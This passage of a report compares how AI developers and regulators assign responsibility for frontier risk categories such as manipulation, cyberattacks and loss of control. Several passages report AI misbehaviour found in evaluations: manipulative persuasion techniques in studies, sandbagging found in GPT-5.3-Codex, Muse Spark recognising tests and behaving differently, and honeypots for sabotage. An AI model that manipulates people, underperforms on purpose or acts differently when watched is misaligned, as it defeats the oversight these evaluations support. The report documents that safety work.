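| Finance | Both versions were more effective, and the manipulative one strengthened existing opinions most | More people invested their bonus; no significant effect on asking for advice |
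| Health | The manipulative version reversed more opinions; the other strengthened fewer than the cards did | No significant effect |

An AI judge also checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to the outcome in those conversations.

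The main results therefore measure persuasion by any means, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy". This isn't a serious problem for the framework, since a model that persuades people with selectively chosen facts could also do a lot of damage. It does mean that counting manipulative phrases is a poor substitute for the human studies, though it is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

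In the larger study, 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US showed a statistically significant difference. Akbulut and colleagues warn that results from one region may not apply elsewhere, yet the efficacy results in the Gemini 3 Pro safety report came only from the UK. This is a reason to question the earlier safety decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because a statistically significant difference between countries may be far too small to put a model near a threshold for severe harm.

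Both studies are far from that threshold. Persuading somebody to donate part of a $3 bonus after one conversation is weak evidence of whether a model could change an election. Causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical, but this limit means that whoever judges the CCL has to extrapolate far from the scores. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) said that the company was looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, and that it also planned to test audio, video, images and AI agents.

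### Who carried out the manipulation tests

The author lists support Shah and Farquhar's description of a partner team. The manipulation study has twelve authors and the stealth paper has nine, and no one is on both lists. Lewis Ho, who co-wrote the stealth paper, does appear in King's acknowledgements, so the two groups evidently had some contact.

Practical reasons favor a separate team for manipulation tests. A cybersecurity tester can run a challenge 200 times overnight, but a manipulation tester needs paid participants and approval from an ethics committee. Google DeepMind's committee is internal but chaired by outside academics. Manipulation testers also need to know how to word surveys and debrief people they have misled, which few specialists in AI monitoring will have been trained to do.

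El-Sayed is also an author of the 2026 study, so at least one person worked on the subject both before and after it became a category. Frontier Safety may once have done part of this work. A reader of its August 2024 post mentioned the team's "recent work on persuasion" and asked whether it planned more experiments with people. By 2026, ASAT was crediting those experiments to another team. It isn't clear when the work moved, and no source connects the move to version 3.

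### Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Neither company is known to have been responding to the other.

Google lists manipulation as a risk category and OpenAI no longer does, but both expected society to provide part of the protection against it. Google cited "the viability of social defenses" and the relatively slow development of harm from manipulation to argue against very costly security for models capable of it. OpenAI had cited social defenses to help justify removing the category.

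Google DeepMind's studies also resemble the persuasion tests that OpenAI outlined in 2023, and they show that a developer can run such tests on a current model at a reasonable scale. They don't refute OpenAI's decision, which depended mainly on whether the harm was severe enough, because the stakes in the experiments were too small to settle that question. Google DeepMind now has a team with a tested method and a level to compare the results with, while OpenAI has no corresponding duty to test.

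### Changes after the misalignment levels

ASAT's priorities changed considerably between early 2025 and July 2026. The team put more effort into monitoring AI agents and started two new areas, stress testing and "Deep Alignment". In Deep Alignment, researchers work with the Gemini teams to better align current models. The team had previously avoided this work because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks.

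Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team created the two areas "in response to increased capabilities" in AI models. They added that near-future Gemini models might drive AI research themselves, in which case it would be important to have aligned those models first. Neither explanation mentions a risk category.

The dates are also evidence that the categories did not cause the work on monitoring. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that empirical work on monitoring had become a priority "a couple of years ago". That would be around mid-2024, more than six months before the framework included any misalignment levels.

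The Loss of Control team is a more plausible example of staffing that followed the framework. Its job of preparing for internal use of misaligned systems closely matches version 3.1's rules on high-risk internal use. But the advertisement is undated, so it doesn't show whether the rules or the team came first. Even if the rules came first, the same increase in capabilities could have led to both.

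Some of the newer tests also fit the framework, though they weren't a response to it. ASAT has built "honeypot" tests, which use situations from real deployment to see whether a model will take an opportunity for sabotage, and Gram, an automated system that looks for sabotage and investigates its causes. Google could use both when it assesses a model's tendencies at the new misalignment level, but the framework doesn't require either. Shah and Farquhar write that a project on alignment tests is usually either important or tractable, but not both, and they doubt that honeypots would catch a very competent schemer.

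The framework as a whole has had a clearer effect than any single category. Shah and Farquhar credit it with getting Google to start on safeguards such as probes well before it needed them. Probes detect misuse from a model's internal activity and were difficult to add to Google's products. They also say the team can no longer adapt to new recruits as freely as before, because it has more continuing responsibilities. They don't list these, but regular risk assessments of new models are presumably among them.

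Staff probably influenced the misalignment category more than the category influenced staffing. ASAT led the work on the framework, was already studying misalignment in 2024, and takes credit for making Google the first company to include a section on it. The April 2026 merger of the misalignment and ML R&D categories is a small test of whether staffing follows the categories. If it did so closely, there should have been some sign of a combined team. Three months later, Shah and Farquhar still described misalignment as distinct from automated AI research, and neither of their July posts mentions such a team. Frontier Safety's known teams divide the work by task, such as measuring risk or controlling a model. Only the specialists in cyberattacks and manipulation do work that matches a single category, and at least in manipulation, their research came before the category.

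## Do other developers and the law require a named owner for each category?

Of Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, xAI has come closest to promising an owner for each risk category, but it removed the list of areas from its framework after six months. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one officer is responsible for the whole policy. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* assigns that responsibility to two senior posts. European and Californian rules call for developers to organise responsibility in some way, but neither requires an owner for each category.

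| Developer | Version and date | Owner for each category, one officer, or neither? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | One officer for the whole policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final decision with the chief executive |
| Meta | Version 2, 8 April 2026 | Two officers for the whole process | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
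| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Neither | "Risk owners", with no areas, posts or names |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Unclear | The 2025 version placed frontier models under a company-wide AI governance programme |

OpenAI divides responsibility more finely than any of these, with leaders for its three Tracked Categories. But it described those leaders in a press statement, so it can change the arrangement without revising a policy.

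### xAI's plan for three risk owners

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework for future versions of Grok, its AI model. The company planned to designate risk owners responsible for "proactively mitigating Grok's risks". For example, weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control would each have one owner. These areas correspond closely to the dangers the draft covered, so xAI was planning nearly one owner per category.

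xAI also left the draft's thresholds blank, suggesting values such as 15% on a test of practical virology, and promised an updated version within three months.

Six months later, xAI's updated *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, replaced the stated intention to designate owners with "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners" and dropped the three areas. The change of tense suggests progress, but the new sentence contains less information than the old one. It doesn't show whether xAI has one risk owner or several.

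The August version did set definite limits that an owner could be judged by. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to keep its dishonesty rate below a very generous limit of 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) also required the risk owners to conduct periodic audits to enforce the framework and to watch for critical incidents through internal tests, automatic alerts and public comments on the social network X.

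A weakness of the audit duty is that it makes people check their own work. At the time, xAI relied on its models' basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks, since outside assessors had found the models less able than a human professional. If a cyber risk owner had approved that approach, the same person could have had to audit whether it was carried out properly. A second person would be more likely to notice if the models improved and the refusals were no longer enough.

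xAI (2026) rewrote the framework again with effect from 30 June. The audits disappeared from the risk owners' duties, and so did the two numerical limits. The risk owners now appear only in the chapter on incident reporting, where they remain responsible for reducing risks and watching for incidents. Meanwhile, the list of risk domains grew to four, because xAI added harmful manipulation to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. Nobody reading the framework can tell whether manipulation has an owner.

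xAI also never made the risk owners responsible for running tests. In 2025, it built its test of restricted biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and used outside assessors for cyberattacks. Its risk owners would therefore mostly be answerable for keeping the risk acceptable, while somebody else could build and run the evaluations. Even the February draft, carried out in full, might have left the evaluation owners unnamed.

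None of the four texts names a risk owner, and a company's statement that it designates owners does not show that it has appointed any.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's arrangement is more definite. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, handles reports of violations and proposes changes to the policy. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

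The role is older than the current policy. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 announcement, reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, would take over from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and chief technology officer. Both men held senior technical posts while in the role, so Anthropic gave it to people who were also involved in developing its models.

Under version 3.4, "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers what the models can do, how they could cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts to comment. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

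Anthropic therefore has the same two people judge the thresholds and accept the remaining risk, whereas OpenAI divides these duties between its Safety Advisory Group and its chief executive. The main advantage of having one officer is that an outsider knows whom to ask about a bad decision. But the phrase "internal subject matter experts" is about as vague as OpenAI's "our team". Anthropic may well have separate specialists for biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but the policy doesn't assign the tests in any of these areas to a team.

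The power to interpret the policy matters most where a threshold is hard to define. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

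Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, admitting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was what to do if AI sped up research while something else slowed it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled researchers' output, so progress continued at its usual speed. In July, Anthropic clarified that this would not count, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. The opposite reading is also defensible, since the tools would be just as powerful. Before July, the officer would have had to judge which reading to apply.

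An officer with this much power needs supervision, and Anthropic has provided some. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one of the possible recipients is an executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether its decisions were right.

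### What version 3 changed for the testers

Version 3 of the policy, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development.

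Version 3 kept the single officer and made the reporting more centralised. Version 2 had introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, and Version 3 introduced the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report must assess each threat model and then give an overall level of risk for all of them. Specialists can write the separate parts, but somebody has to combine them, which gives Anthropic a regular chance to notice dangers that cross categories.

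The rewrite also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for reducing risk. Anthropic organised it by kind of work (security, alignment, safeguards and policy) rather than by the dangers that the thresholds describe. Someone responsible for safeguards would presumably work on several of those dangers, so the roadmap gives Anthropic little reason to create a separate group for each threshold.

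The current policy has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- working in high-stakes settings where a misaligned model could commit serious sabotage;
- automating research in important fields, for which Anthropic tests only AI research for now.

Anthropic's table of threat models omits cyberattacks, although METR found them to be one of the three dangers that recur across developers' policies. Anthropic can still test for them, because the table sets only the minimum that its Risk Reports must cover. But Anthropic's cybersecurity testers have no threshold in this policy to measure a model against, while OpenAI's have two, so owning the cyber evaluation is a different job at each company even if the tests are identical.

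A framework can change testers' work without changing who does it. The best evidence that Anthropic's policy affects its testers is an earlier revision to the testing schedule. Until October 2024, the policy required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a trained model. Anthropic found that this "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over making the tests broader and better, so it extended the interval to six months. In the same revision, it dropped the idea of having the board approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests were changing too often.

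Anthropic's arrangement is also voluntary. The company addresses legal requirements such as California's Senate Bill 53 in separate documents, so the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties presumably carry less legal weight than if they were in the framework it publishes under that law.

### Meta's two executives

Meta released version 2 of its framework with *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. The Chief AI Officer oversees all evaluation and mitigation. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, is responsible for carrying out risk assessments, implementing safeguards and producing reports.

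Meta requires the Chief AI Officer to give the director enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work. The rule is useful because an owner without computing time can't run the tests. It is also hard to enforce, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director, who would be the one to complain about a shortage.

The same two executives judge the results and assign each model a risk level before safeguards, which determines the protections it needs. Meta is inconsistent about who approves deployment. One passage lets either executive approve a model or demand more testing, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The difference matters only if the two disagree. Under the first passage, the director could then check a launch by demanding more tests, but under the second, the director would mostly be giving advice.

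Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report violations, anonymously if they wish. All reports will eventually reach the company's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so a complaint that the director ignored a bad test result would go to the director too. Anthropic's rule is better here because a board member must be able to receive complaints about the company's officer.

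Meta soon used this arrangement for a new model, Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, names the two posts as the key decision-makers. They rated the model High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" afterwards. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff also took part in the review.

The report's title page credits both a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and an AI security team. This is better evidence of who did the testing than anything in the framework, but it doesn't show which team tested which category. The security team may have run the cyber tests, or it may have worked on protecting the model from theft, which the report also covers.

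Muse Spark illustrates what central responsibility can achieve. Apollo Research found that the model recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This is a loss-of-control problem, but it could make results in every category unreliable. Meta investigated and found signs that the model's awareness had changed its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. Meta also checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on dangerous capability tests and did not find sufficient evidence that it was.

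OpenAI didn't report a comparable check on its self-improvement tests after Apollo found sandbagging in GPT-5.3-Codex. One report is weak evidence that Meta's structure, in which one team's name covers both alignment and preparedness, explains the difference. Separate teams could have done the same if someone had told them to compare findings. Meta also conceded that a sufficiently strategic model could make the whole evaluation look credible.

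### Microsoft's company-wide programme

Microsoft is harder to classify. The first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) placed the company's most advanced models under the same AI governance programme as its other models and systems. The February 2026 version lists the high-risk capabilities that Microsoft tracks, which serve as its risk categories.

A general programme suits a company that sells AI in many products, because product teams don't each need their own procedure. But outsiders may find it difficult to tell which part of the programme is responsible for a rare and extreme danger. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, who signed the foreword to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). She is an obvious person to ask about responsibility, but her title does not establish that she owns the risks in the frontier framework or the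 tests for them.

### Four kinds of responsibility in Europe's code

The European Union's code of practice has the most detailed rules on this subject. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Developers who sign it agree to define responsibilities clearly at every level of the company. The code distinguishes four kinds:

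- **Oversight** means supervising how the company manages the risks. A committee of the board would normally do this.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the assessments, the safeguards and the response to serious incidents. This falls to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking on them. The code expects an executive who does not also run research or product development.
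- **Assurance** means telling the board or a similar body whether the whole system is adequate. Internal auditors can do this, with outside help where appropriate.

A company that assigns the jobs this way is presumed to comply, but companies can choose another arrangement that suits their size and structure.

The code permits but does not require an owner for each risk category. It expects executives to delegate some responsibility to managers, but its examples are managers of particular research fields or products. Under that arrangement, whoever manages an activity would own the risks it creates. For instance, the head of a coding product might own both the risk that it helps with cyberattacks and the risk that it sabotages a customer's software. Under xAI's February 2025 draft, those two risks would have had different owners.

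A good argument for the code's approach is that the head of a product can delay or change the product, while a specialist in cyber risk may only be able to warn people. The drawback is that the same danger can have five owners in five products, none of whom knows much about it. The code's separate executive for support and monitoring could partly make up for this by employing the specialists.

That separation is the most demanding part of the code for companies that have combined safety with research. Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer in 2024 fits the code's owner role, but someone who runs research would not fit the monitoring role. OpenAI, which has signed the code, put its safety organisation under an executive who is also responsible for research. Neither arrangement is necessarily a breach, because another executive may do the monitoring and the code allows alternatives,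 but a regulator would have reason to ask both companies who does the monitoring.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026.

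These choices are a poor predictor of what the companies publish. Meta names the two posts in charge of its process and describes an internal governance function that reviews the process and a board that oversees compliance. This roughly resembles the code's division of responsibility. xAI adopted the chapter's vocabulary and risk domains in its June 2026 framework but did not say there who holds the four responsibilities.

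xAI may have told the regulator more. Under the code, developers give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, including a description of how they allocate responsibility. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could thus have a detailed list of owners that the AI Office can read and the public can't. Google DeepMind's assertion that responsibilities are allocated "across all levels of the organization" closely follows the code's own wording, so it may be better evidence of what the company has promised to do than of how its teams work.

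### What American state laws add

California's Senate Bill 53 is less specific about responsibility, but it makes more information public. In the frameworks the law requires, large developers must describe the internal governance practices they use to ensure that they follow their procedures, and how they review risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law does not address whether each category has an owner. A developer may name one in its framework, where the public can normally see it.

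xAI's December 2025 framework shows how little detail a developer may think is enough. xAI declared that the document complied with the law and quoted its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. The law itself thus supplies a short list of dangers. xAI did not assign any of them to a named owner.

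The law may discourage developers from being precise about ownership, because they must comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that writes that a named post owns cyber evaluations could break its own framework by leaving the post empty for ten months. A violation would be much harder to prove if the company wrote only that it designates risk owners. There is no direct evidence that this influenced any developer. xAI dropped its three areas in August 2025, before the law was signed, so the law at most partly explains xAI's vagueness.

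The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance with their safety protocols. The state later agreed to amend the act to bring it closer to California's law. Even the original version would not have required an owner for each category, since one compliance officer could have covered them all. That officer also might not have been able to tell a good biology test from a bad one.

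Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits. Unlike a reader of a published framework, an auditor can ask who ran a test and whether that person had the time and authority to do it properly. But the audit requirement does not itself require a company to name an owner. If a company's framework makes "our team" responsible for the tests, an auditor can confirm that a team ran them but has no basis for objecting that nobody in particular was in charge. The public would learn who the owners were only if the published results included that detail.

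### What an independent score can measure

Independent assessors have begun to compare the frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries. One assessment uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practices, including those in nuclear power, aviation and finance. The assessors chose this standard because the public may expect as much assurance from AI companies as from those industries.

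xAI objected to comparisons of this kind in 2025. xAI argued that managing AI risk is unlike standard risk management in fields such as aerospace engineering, because people keep finding new uses for AI models and mostly use them in private. This is a fair reason to doubt that a developer can list every way its model might cause harm. It is not a reason to leave the known dangers without an owner. If anything, an unpredictable risk needs one more, because somebody has to notice when it changes.

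A total score based on 65 criteria is a poor measure of how companies assign ownership. A company could score well without identifying its testers if it describes its thresholds, safeguards and security in detail, or score badly because its tests are poor even though it names every owner. Assessors who score published frameworks also mostly grade what companies have written, so xAI could earn more credit for the three risk owners in its February 2025 draft than a company that had appointed three but never mentioned them.
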